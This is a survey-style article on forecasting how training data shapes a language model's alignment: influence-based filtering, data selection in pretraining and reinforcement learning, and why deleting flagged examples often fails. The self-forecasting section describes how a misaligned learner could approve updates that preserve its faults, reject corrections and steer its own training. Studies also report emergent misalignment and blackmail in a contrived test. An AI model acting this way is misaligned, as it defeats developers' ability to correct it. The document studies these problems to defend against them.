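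They first tried the classifier on a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and deliberately shallow coding help. It found 2% of the shallow coding answers without the forecast and 21% with it. Part of the difference came from the wording of the classifier's instructions, since a more neutral prompt alone raised the figure to 9%.

The main test used 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, all of which had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. The forecast-based method removed 244 of them, and the team removed 244 at random as a control. The table shows how much fine-tuning then raised the share of misaligned answers, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes.

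| Learner | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Filtering worked better than training on everything, but on GPT-4.1 random removal worked better still. The effects are also small, and only the improvement on Qwen3.5-4B is clearly larger than the half-point change that Chen and colleagues consider too small to matter. Oddly, removing a random quarter of ordinary conversations doubled the same model's misalignment. The team's error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, which could explain much of this table.

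Filtering had a clearer effect when there was more to remove. After the team replaced a tenth of the conversations with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron. Removing a random half of the data did not help.

Multiple-choice answers may not match behaviour in conversation. The team therefore used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds long conversations with another and a judge rates, from 1 to 10, how concerning the second model's behaviour is. They ran 1,500 audits of GPT-4.1 for each version of the data. The average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the conversations and 2.91 after training on those kept by forecast-based filtering. The last two scores are too close to distinguish. In shorter audits of up to ten turns, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly worse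 than the one trained on all of it.

One likely reason is that the forecaster learned to predict multiple-choice results for whole datasets, while filtering requires predicting how a single example would affect open-ended behaviour.

### Forecasting loss curves and values

Forecasts of ordinary training results are more accurate, partly because the forecaster can see the start of the run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with its settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The runs covered pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a reward. A skill score of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last visible value, and 1 means it is perfect.

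On loss curves, the best language model had a skill of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the best method that only extends the curve. On noisy reward curves, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. Failures were much harder to predict. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, no method that forecast from the curves caught half of the runs that later failed.

Examples of related runs improved the forecasts most. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the curves of three similar past runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39%, and choosing those runs from a larger database helped more because it contained closer matches. Letting the models run code and search the literature made little difference.

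The team also tested whether language models could predict the effect of a change before it appeared in the curve. They trained 72 small models, half of which stopped updating their token embeddings from step 150, after the visible part of the run. Given a description of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual rise was 0.116. Every pair tested the same change, so the language models may be less accurate on changes whose effects are less familiar.

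Predicting changes in a model's values is closer to the alignment problem, and the results so far are mixed. In one experiment, researchers ranked 265 values by how strongly a model's answers expressed them. They then tried to predict which values would rise or fall by comparing the training data with each value, using gradients, activations and text embeddings. Most forecasts were better than chance, but much of the success came from a single factor, whether training made the model refuse more or fewer requests.

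Training on buggy code weakened some values related to safety. Forecasts based on text embeddings missed this because the prompts looked like ordinary programming, while forecasts based on activations were moderately accurate. Another dataset paired safer answers with more harmful ones to teach a model to prefer the safer ones. The model was forecast to become safer, but it became less safe because even the preferred answers were worse than what it would have written itself. A forecast can therefore get the direction of change wrong if it ignores how the model already behaves. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies the related question of when training on some values also changes others, to help developers decide which values to train for.

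### The learner as its own forecaster

On AlignmentForecastBench, learners predicting the effects of their own training scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing, even though an example's effect depends on the learner. Chen and colleagues caution that the learners in the test set were weaker than the other forecasters, so the score may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

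Other research gives little reason to expect a model to predict itself better than another model could. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, and attributed this ability to introspection. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B could predict each other's behaviour as well as their own after training on the same data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that teaching a model to predict itself also changes the behaviour it is predicting, so its answers partly describe the model as it was before that training. All three papers concern a model's present behaviour, which a developer can observe directly and which is easier to predict than its behaviour after further training.

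Training a model to forecast the result of fine-tuning has shown some promise. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on bad advice in different fields and recorded how each copy answered questions in other fields. They then trained the original model to give the same answers as each copy when it had only seen examples of the bad advice in its prompt. A model with 4 billion parameters predicted the resulting misalignment better than simpler methods did, including on fields left out of this training, but one with 0.5 billion parameters did not. The researchers could not reproduce very surprising effects in models small enough for their experiments, so they did not test the method on the cases where it would be most useful.

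If self-forecasting became reliable, it could support an inductive argument for keeping a model aligned throughout training:

1. At some early point, the learner is aligned and can predict what an update would do to it.
2. It honestly reports those predictions, and the developer rejects any update that would make it misaligned or worse at vetting later updates.
3. The next version is therefore also aligned and able to vet its own updates, so the same reasoning applies again.

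This argument is appealing because the vetting improves along with the model. A fixed outside forecaster might eventually fail to predict what a much more capable model would learn from its data. Developers would also have a commercial reason to use the model's predictions about its own updates, because they could use them to find useful updates as well as reject harmful ones.

The argument depends on the first version being aligned. A misaligned learner could approve the updates that preserve its faults and reject the ones that would correct them, and the same induction would then keep it misaligned. Its forecasts might still look excellent on every case the developer could check. It could also influence its training without being good at forecasting, for example by behaving in a particular way whenever it expects a reward, so that training reinforces that behaviour. A model could therefore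 become able to interfere with its training before it can give useful advice about it.

Honest mistakes also accumulate. Suppose each round has a 0.1% chance of admitting an update that permanently damages the learner's ability to vet later ones. The chance of completing 1,000 rounds without such an update is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. An independent forecaster and regular retraining tests could catch some of these mistakes, but they would have to keep up with a learner that changes after every update.

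## Selecting data while the learner keeps changing

A forecast made before training is based on the learner at that point, but the learner changes before it sees most of the data. An example that would help early in a run may be useless or harmful later, so a developer has to decide how often to recompute the forecasts. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the learner generates its own training data.

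### Why forecasts go stale

An example's effect depends on what the model has already learned. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. Training on the dog example improved its performance on sparrows in the first stage, since both are animals, but worsened it in the second. Retraining without the dog example confirmed the reversal.

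Rankings of real text can change just as much. In one example from *MATES*, a Wikipedia passage about American football ranked second in usefulness among 80,000 sampled texts after a 1-billion-parameter model had been pretrained for 20,000 steps. After 30,000 steps, it ranked about 23,000th.

The effect also depends on what the learner sees next. Let $\delta_k$ again be the difference in parameters between runs with and without the example. With the Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian, each later batch $B_k$ changes it to

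$$\delta_{k+1} \approx \delta_k - \eta\sum_{z\in B_k} g_z\,\langle g_z,\,\delta_k\rangle$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient for example $z$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate divided by the batch size. A later example weakens the effect only if its gradient overlaps with $\delta_k$. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, illustrate this with an early text about quantum computing. If many later texts cover the same subject, the first one ends up making little difference.

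In their pretraining runs, data from the first few steps had a large effect on the final model, data from the long middle stretch had little, and data from near the end had more again. Selecting data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as selecting throughout, and took less than a fifth of the computation. This shortcut would be riskier for a safety filter because the pattern describes averages. A rare kind of harmful text from the middle stretch could keep most of its effect, since little later data resembles it.

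### How often to rescore

*MATES* updates its scores every 10,000 steps. It samples some texts, trains the current learner on each one for a single step, and records how the loss on a reference task changes. A small language model learns to predict these changes from the text, then scores the whole pool for the next 10,000 steps. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects never rose above 0.5 when the researchers trained this scorer only once, but reached about 0.7 with regular updates.

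Other methods score every batch. This is practical because, as with In-Run Data Shapley, an ordinary backward pass already produces the quantities used to compute the scores. GREATS, a 2024 method, picks the best examples from each batch this way, and *OPUS* (2026) adapts the idea to pretraining with AdamW. *DAiSy* (2026) predicts each text's usefulness from an embedding with a linear formula, which it refits every ten steps, so it never runs the learner on rejected candidates.

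The table shows the selection overhead as a share of ordinary training. DsDm scores the data once with a separate model, so it relies on scores transferring between models.

| When it scores | Method | Learner | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | LESS | 410 million parameters, pretraining | about 3,800% |
| Once | DsDm | 410 million, pretraining | 69% |
| Every 10,000 steps | *MATES* | 410 million, pretraining | 28% |
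| Every 10,000 steps | *MATES* | 1 billion, pretraining | 13% |
| Every batch | GREATS | 8 billion, fine-tuning | 9% |
| Every batch | *DAiSy* | 124 million, pretraining | 6% |

The settings differ, but scoring more often doesn't have to take more computation. LESS takes so much here because it computes a gradient for every text in a huge pool, while GREATS scores only the candidates for the next batch. Still, even a small overhead can use up most of the time saved by training for fewer steps. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) found that GREATS matched the final accuracy of ordinary training in 88% of the steps but took 96% as long.

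The same paper proposes using the rest of each batch as the target, which removes the need for trusted examples. When 20% of the responses were corrupted, 3.6% of the examples this method selected were corrupted, compared with 9.8% for GREATS. The method presumably depends on most of the batch being sound, so it would not help with a set like the bad career advice, where every example is harmful.

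Scoring every batch also means relying on one-step forecasts, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Rescoring at checkpoints leaves time for more careful estimates. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, found that most of the old scores can be reused. They saved the gradients of 10,000 fine-tuning examples at step 80 and combined them with fresh target gradients at step 120. The resulting ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with a full recalculation, but its top 10% missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the full recalculation's top 10%. Recomputing the gradients for only the top 30% recovered the correct top 10% in all seven settings and made the gradient stage about 3.5 times faster.

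The developer can also compare the old and new scores of the recomputed examples without extra computation. If they disagree, the learner has changed too much and the developer should recompute more. Gradients saved at step 40, when the learner was changing faster, were much less reliable. The same approach could work for a filter that removes the top-ranked harmful examples, but it would miss an example whose score had risen from far down the list.

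Up-to-date scores did not guarantee good selection. The pool was half mathematics problems and half general instructions, and the target was mathematics. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all mathematics problems, most of them short. The model trained on them solved 26.3% of the test problems, compared with 38.9% after random selection. When Su and colleagues used the same scores with quotas for source and length, the model solved 55.3%, or 51.0% if they recomputed only the top 30%.

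### When the learner writes its own data

In reinforcement learning, the learner makes a set of attempts, called *rollouts*, and receives a reward for each. The developer updates the learner to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and the updated learner produces the next set. A rollout therefore affects the final model both through the update and through the data that the changed learner produces afterwards. Most attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, so they leave out the second effect.

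Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round at a time, when the rollouts are fixed. They work with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far the learner moves in each round. Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The *advantage* $\hat A(s,a)$ estimates how much better that action is than the learner's average. Their behaviour measure is

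$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

which rises when better-than-average actions become more likely. Each recorded action gets a one-step score for its effect on $f$. Their filter drops records with negative scores, updates the learner on the rest and collects new rollouts.

Across six games and control tasks, this method matched ordinary PPO's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. In a test on making a language model less toxic, the filter dropped about half of the responses and cut the total running time to about a quarter. The most harmful records often had wrong advantage estimates, such as a bad move credited as a good one. But removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, perhaps because the records' combined effect is not the sum of their individual effects.

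The measure $f$ comes from the reward, so this filter would keep examples that teach misaligned behaviour if that behaviour is rewarded. A target separate from the reward could help. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, compare each response's gradient with the gradient from a set of solutions that people prefer. They drop responses whose gradients point the other way and give more weight to those whose gradients agree most. This raised accuracy on school mathematics by 6 to 13 percentage points over PPO across five models. It also helped to detect responses that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a reward for correct answers would miss.

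One-round scores can also have the wrong sign in the long run. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found records in a Moon-landing game that seemed harmful within their own round but improved the final learner. Their estimate follows a record's effect through later rounds:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (I-\eta H_k)\,\delta_k + C_k\,\delta_{\text{start}}$$

The first term is the familiar effect of later updates. In the second term, $\delta_{\text{start}}$ is the difference at the start of the current round, and $C_k$ describes how that difference changes the rollouts, and therefore the update.

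The linear datamodeling score was 0.19 on one robot-control task and 0.22 on another, up from 0.06 and 0.14 with TracIn. Both scores are still low. The second term added almost nothing, but the test covered only two rounds. Over a long run, a behaviour that earns a reward will appear in more rollouts and earn more rewards, so the second term could matter much more. Liu and colleagues caution that this term may not always be small.

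The filter runs up to five rounds of normal training, scores all the records, then returns to the starting point and retrains without the worst ones. On average, it needed 43% fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO, but it saved time on only four of six tasks because it trains on each set twice.

### BehaviorTrace

A method that improves rewards may still be unable to find which rollouts taught a particular behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests for this ability with BehaviorTrace, a set of experiments in which the cause of the behaviour is known. The experiments train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short round of supervised fine-tuning introduces the link. During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts can earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT".

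In an earlier, very similar set-up, Nautiyal checked that the bonus rollouts strengthened the behaviour. Retraining without them lowered the behaviour's rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of randomly chosen rollouts had no effect.

The attribution methods were about as good at finding rollouts that had received the bonus as ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour. Of the rollouts the attribution methods ranked highest, 38% to 42% had received the bonus, compared with 39% to 42% for gradient size and about 9% expected by chance.

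The training algorithm explains this. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover that group. A group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update. The bonuses created differences within groups and therefore larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the learner was training on varied rewards, and most of those steps came early. They could not separate rollouts within a step, because these tests stored only one combined gradient per step. Among the early steps that produced an update, every method did about as well as chance.

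Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response and tested whether the scores could separate responses containing "QZXBT" from other responses to the same prompt. By this point, between 82% and 93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual. A simple measure of each response's probability under the learner did at least as well as any gradient method. The table shows the AUROC after adjusting for that probability, where 0.5 is chance.

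| Run | Gradient direction | Gradient size only | Final rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 70% |

The three runs differed only in their random seeds but led to different conclusions about which method works. Generating new responses from the second model lowered its direction score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. BehaviorTrace therefore could not reliably trace the behaviour to particular rollouts, even though removing the right ones had a clear effect.

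The one consistent signal came from the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone, which had cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30 with a target built from the word's appearances in real responses. A target made by putting the word at the start of a reply gave values near zero or below. In a whole response, the other tokens probably drown out this signal, as the innocuous words in long harmful answers did for DABUF.

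These results come from one small model and a behaviour that a text search could find. The logs did not include the original text, so the tests on separate responses used newly generated ones. The tests also used only one attribution method, a form of cosine similarity. Methods that track effects across rounds might do better, but they would need to pass the same checks against gradient size, response probability and repeated runs.

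### Past influence and future value in pretraining

An accurate account of which examples shaped a model would not tell a developer what to train on next. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that data that built an ability may be redundant once the model has it, while data that has contributed little so far may become useful after the model learns the prerequisites. They define the value of a change to the data as depending on the current checkpoint, the rest of the data mixture and the remaining training budget. The budget matters because a model that repeats a filtered subset many times can do worse than one trained on unfiltered web text, as several studies they cite found.

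They report no new experiments but propose using attribution to discover general properties of useful data. A ranking applies only to the run that produced it, but a property such as a certain style of explanation could guide selection in other runs. Driss and colleagues' weighting rule is a step in this direction because it applies to new data, although it does not explain why an example is useful.

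Matlin and colleagues also propose a test of their position. Researchers would use attribution to find a property in one collection of text, then use that property to select data from a separate collection without any further attribution. They would compare the result with simpler methods, such as quality classifiers or filters based on how predictable a text is. Every method would get the same total compute, including the compute attribution used to find the property. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if attribution does not do better than the simpler methods.

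Existing results meet only part of this standard. *MATES* matched random selection with 43% of the total computation, including the computation used for selection, but it ranks examples for one run and does not identify a general property of them. IF-Guide, the main example that Matlin and colleagues discuss, reduced toxicity far more by suppressing selected tokens than by deleting whole documents. Its larger models trained on the same text in which it had found those tokens, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on new text or beat a low-compute token classifier when both use the same total compute.

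The proposal also has an internal tension. If the value of data depends on the learner's state, a fixed property will eventually become a poor guide too, unless researchers establish when in training it applies.

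## Why removing flagged examples can leave the behaviour in place

After scoring the examples, developers usually delete the worst ones and train on the rest. Deletion has worked best when the harm came from a distinct group of examples, often one that researchers had added themselves. It has done much less to change the habits that models pick up from ordinary fine-tuning data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) appears to determine much of how a released model behaves. In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, without the reinforcement learning that normally follows. These models scored much like the production versions on tests of alignment, refusals and cheating at coding tasks. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families, but for Gemini, cleaning the SFT data looked like a promising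 way to make the model safer.

### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tested deletion on seven behaviours that distinguish the open model OLMo 3 7B after SFT from the same model before it:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
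- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

To save compute, they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's SFT data. They started from OLMo 3 after *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and SFT that focuses on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers.

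They scored every training example for each behaviour in four ways:

- *EK-FAC* estimated the example's influence on a set of target queries.
- A *probe* measured how far the example's activations pointed towards the behaviour. They trained it on responses that a larger OLMo model wrote to show either the behaviour or its opposite.
- An *activation method*, adapted from Goodfire's work, compared the shift in activations that SFT caused on the example with the shift it caused on questions that bring out the behaviour.
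- A *language-model judge*, Gemini 3 Flash, read the example and rated how likely it was to encourage the behaviour, even indirectly.

For each method, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples, retrained from the mid-trained model and compared the result with removing 10% at random. They then repeated this with 25%. For most behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal. The exception was refusal, which filtering with the probe or the judge reduced most. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the resulting model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too, so its fine-tuning had probably just gone badly.

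The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern". For both-sides framing, the team also removed progressively more data. The behaviour declined, but it declined just as fast when they removed examples at random.

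Next, they trained the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, although formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal, however, did not increase. They then took the quarter of the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data, and refusal returned. This is good evidence that those examples cause it.

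### When the harmful data has a known source

These failures could mean that the scoring methods were bad. To check, Rosser and Lee ran a positive control, a test on a problem that filtering should be able to solve. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

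| Examples removed | Share of the risky advice removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Ranked by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Ranked by the activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Ranked by the probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Ranked by the language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| All the risky advice | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here, so their failure on most of the OLMo behaviours needs another explanation. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 800 answers per model.

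In the bad-advice study by Paulo and colleagues, influence scores did better than the WildGuard classifier, the reverse of the ranking on the financial mixture. One reason is that their data was all harmful, whereas half of the financial mixture was harmless and a capable reader could find nearly all of the harmful half. When they instead used an even mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard did nearly as well as EK-FAC.

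The amount removed matters as well. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the data, so a perfect filter would still have left their half-bad mixture with 37.5% bad advice. Rosser and Lee removed as many examples as there were harmful ones, so a perfect filter would have removed all the harmful ones. Filtering with the judge left 163 pieces of risky advice in the data, and filtering with EK-FAC left 1,751. In the bad-advice study, the 295 examples in a random 5% of the data were enough to cause the full damage, although 1% caused little. If risky financial advice behaves similarly, a filter has to find nearly all of it before the model improves much.

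Neither reason fully accounts for EK-FAC's result. The activation method left slightly more of the risky advice in the data than EK-FAC did, yet the misalignment rate was half as high. The choice of target may explain some of this. Paulo and colleagues' target contrasted aligned answers with misaligned ones, whereas Rosser and Lee describe only a set of target queries. Without such a contrast, the scores could reflect style or subject. The content filters also differed. WildGuard is a general harm classifier, whereas the judge had a description of the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues accept that better measures of harmfulness than WildGuard may exist.

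### Behaviours that the model already had

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why the OLMo behaviours persisted. Many examples across the SFT data may each contribute a little, so that no small group is responsible. Or the mid-trained model may already contain an assistant character with these habits, which almost any training on an assistant's responses brings out.

They favour the idea that the character already existed before SFT, and they tested it in two ways. First, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay,", which often makes it act more like an assistant. Most of the behaviours moved towards their post-SFT levels, and some reached them, but refusal did not increase. Second, they cut off responses from the published SFT model just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model also showed most of the behaviours,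 and only refusal and validating feelings seemed to be newly learned in SFT.

Validating feelings is therefore hard to explain, because the behaviour was apparently new and still persisted after filtering. Refusal may be easier to remove because little other data teaches it. A model trained only on coding problems learns to validate feelings to some extent but does not learn to refuse.

If training on nearly any assistant response brings out a behaviour, deleting a particular tenth of the data has about the same effect as deleting a random tenth. This is an extreme form of the redundancy that makes leave-one-out scores misleading. Even a perfect attribution method would then do no better than chance, so the retraining tests cannot show whether the scores were wrong or no examples mattered much more than the rest.

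The small training run is another limitation. The mid-trained model gave usable answers 14.5% of the time, Rosser and Lee's version 49%, and the published SFT model 98%. A behaviour can therefore score low just because the model failed to act as an assistant. Removing data at random could lower every score this way, which would make random removal harder to beat.

### Objections to the OLMo study

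Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, a safety lab, pointed out that a good part of OLMo's mid-training data resembles its SFT data. Filtering only the SFT data would therefore leave many similar examples in the mid-training data. Rosser and Lee agreed, and said this was why they had repeated some experiments on a version of OLMo 3 that had not gone through mid-training.

That version needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and it then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on it, especially when 10% of the examples were removed to reduce how often the model validated feelings. Training on a single subject also reproduced the behaviours less fully. Both results fit O'Brien's point, but the models that showed less of a behaviour were often also worse assistants.

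One reader thought the study's title, *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, was misleading. The authors replied that they associate filtering with post-training, and agreed that their results do not apply to pretraining data. Another reader suggested that both explanations are true. On this view, training selects a character, and the text features that select it are scattered across the data in ways people cannot recognise. The authors called this reasonable.

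Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall. The most direct challenge to this result came from a reader who tried a quick replication with Claude and found that removing bold from the right examples did help. The reader also found that the mid-trained model used bold in 69% of its answers, not 29%, so much less of the 96% after SFT would be due to the training data. The reader acknowledged that different test questions might explain the disagreement.

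Deliberately planted traits can survive filtering too, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026).

### Replacing responses in Gemini's training data

In June 2026, the team at Google DeepMind investigated why filtering SFT data so often disappoints. They considered seven hypotheses:

1. Mild examples of the behaviour escape the filter, and the model generalises from them.
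2. Subliminal learning passes the behaviour on through unrelated data.
3. The model learned about a Gemini character in pretraining, and SFT data that identifies it as Gemini brings out the whole character.
4. The model infers what kind of assistant would write the remaining responses, and that kind of assistant has the behaviour.
5. The SFT prompts do not cover the test situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
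6. Some prompts cause the behaviour by their presence, however good the responses are.
7. Pretraining fixed the behaviour so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

To narrow these down, they studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. The first is negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong. The second is *date confusion*, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The third is blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

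They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and made several versions of the dataset that differed only in the responses. One kept the original OLMo responses, which came from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Another used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two more used responses from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each version.

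Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the model trained on responses written by Gemini, but not when it trained on the OLMo responses. The results for Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern. Since the prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, the responses must be largely responsible. But negative emotion fell when the team switched to the OLMo prompts, whichever model had written the responses.

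The team also counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting parameters. This evidence is not conclusive, because Tang and colleagues found some transfer, though weak, between models that differ in this way. A single hidden "Gemini" character is also unlikely, because the three traits responded differently. The remaining candidate explanations for date confusion and blackmail are generalisation from mild examples and an assistant character that the model infers from the SFT data.

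In the most important experiment, the team changed the responses to only some of the prompts. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts where either model's response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either response involved role-play. Both traits followed the same pattern.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Gemini responses | Present |
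| Dropped | Gemini responses | Present, almost unchanged |
| OLMo responses | Gemini responses | Absent |
| Gemini responses | OLMo responses | Present |
| OLMo responses | OLMo responses | Absent |

Replacing the responses on 5% to 7% of the prompts was enough to remove either trait, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. The team says related behaviour "leaks in" to fill the gap. They think date confusion comes mainly from prompts about dates, but fits the rest of Gemini's responses well enough to return when those prompts are dropped.

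The blackmail result is less specific than it appears in the table, because almost every selection the team tried affected blackmail, including one with only 89 prompts. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that many parts of the data pass this tendency on.

### What a deletion forecast leaves out

The counterfactual forecasts in most attribution research estimate what happens when examples disappear. If $S$ is a group of examples in the dataset $D$, the effect of deleting it is

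$$\Delta_{\text{delete}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta(D\setminus S))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta(D))\big]$$

If the developer instead puts new examples $S'$ in their place, the effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{replace}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta((D\setminus S)\cup S'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta(D))\big]$$

The difference between them is the effect of adding $S'$ to the remaining data, which no deletion forecast includes.

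A toy calculation shows how much they can differ. Suppose the log-odds of date confusion are the sum of two contributions. Prompts about dates contribute 6 if Gemini wrote the responses and −6 if the responses came from the OLMo data. All other prompts together contribute 3 or −3 in the same two cases.

When every prompt has Gemini's response, the log-odds are 9 and the model is almost always confused. Dropping the date prompts lowers the log-odds to 3, and the model is still confused 95% of the time. Replacing Gemini's responses on the date prompts instead lowers them to −3, or 5%. If only the date prompts have Gemini's responses, the rate is 95% again. These invented numbers reproduce the whole pattern in the table, although the date prompts always carry twice the weight of everything else.

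A method could therefore forecast correctly that deleting the date prompts would change little, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the prompts do not matter. Google DeepMind's team similarly argues, about attribution, that forecasting the effect of removing a few examples makes sense if the behaviour depends on those few, but not if any large enough part of the data would produce it. Replacement also keeps the mix of prompts the same and has a stronger effect on the model than removal does.

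Influence functions can estimate a replacement if the developer already has the new response. Changing example $z$ to $\tilde z$ takes a weight of $1/n$ from the old version and gives it to the new one, so the predicted change is

$$\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta\phi^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tilde z;\hat\theta)\big]$$

The formula can give a large value even when the original example has almost no influence. But it is still a linear estimate, so summing it over hundreds of examples would bring back the problems with group effects.

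Deletion does sometimes work on ordinary training data. It worked when Goodfire dropped harmful preference pairs from OLMo 2's training, although swapping the pairs' labels worked better. Deletion may have been so effective there because the dataset also contained pairs that trained the opposite behaviour, with a refusal as the preferred response, and dropping the harmful pairs would have left nothing to counteract them.

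### Rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting and replacing the same influential examples. They studied *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four open models, they used EK-FAC to rank the SFT examples by influence on 300 target queries. They selected the top 2.5%, which should encourage abstention, and separately the bottom 2.5%, which should discourage it.

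They then deleted each group, doubled its weight in training, or rewrote its responses while keeping the prompts. All runs for a given model used the same data order. Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the forecast, and other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses to abstain made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to answer made the models abstain less.

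The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the team rewrote 2.5% of the responses as abstentions.

| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | Top of the influence ranking | Bottom of the influence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
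| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked better than rewriting randomly selected ones in every model, so the influence scores were informative, even though deleting the same examples showed little sign of it. However, the models became somewhat too cautious. OLMo 2 7B's abstentions were correct 77.0% of the time before rewriting and 67.7% after the team rewrote the bottom group. Its overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

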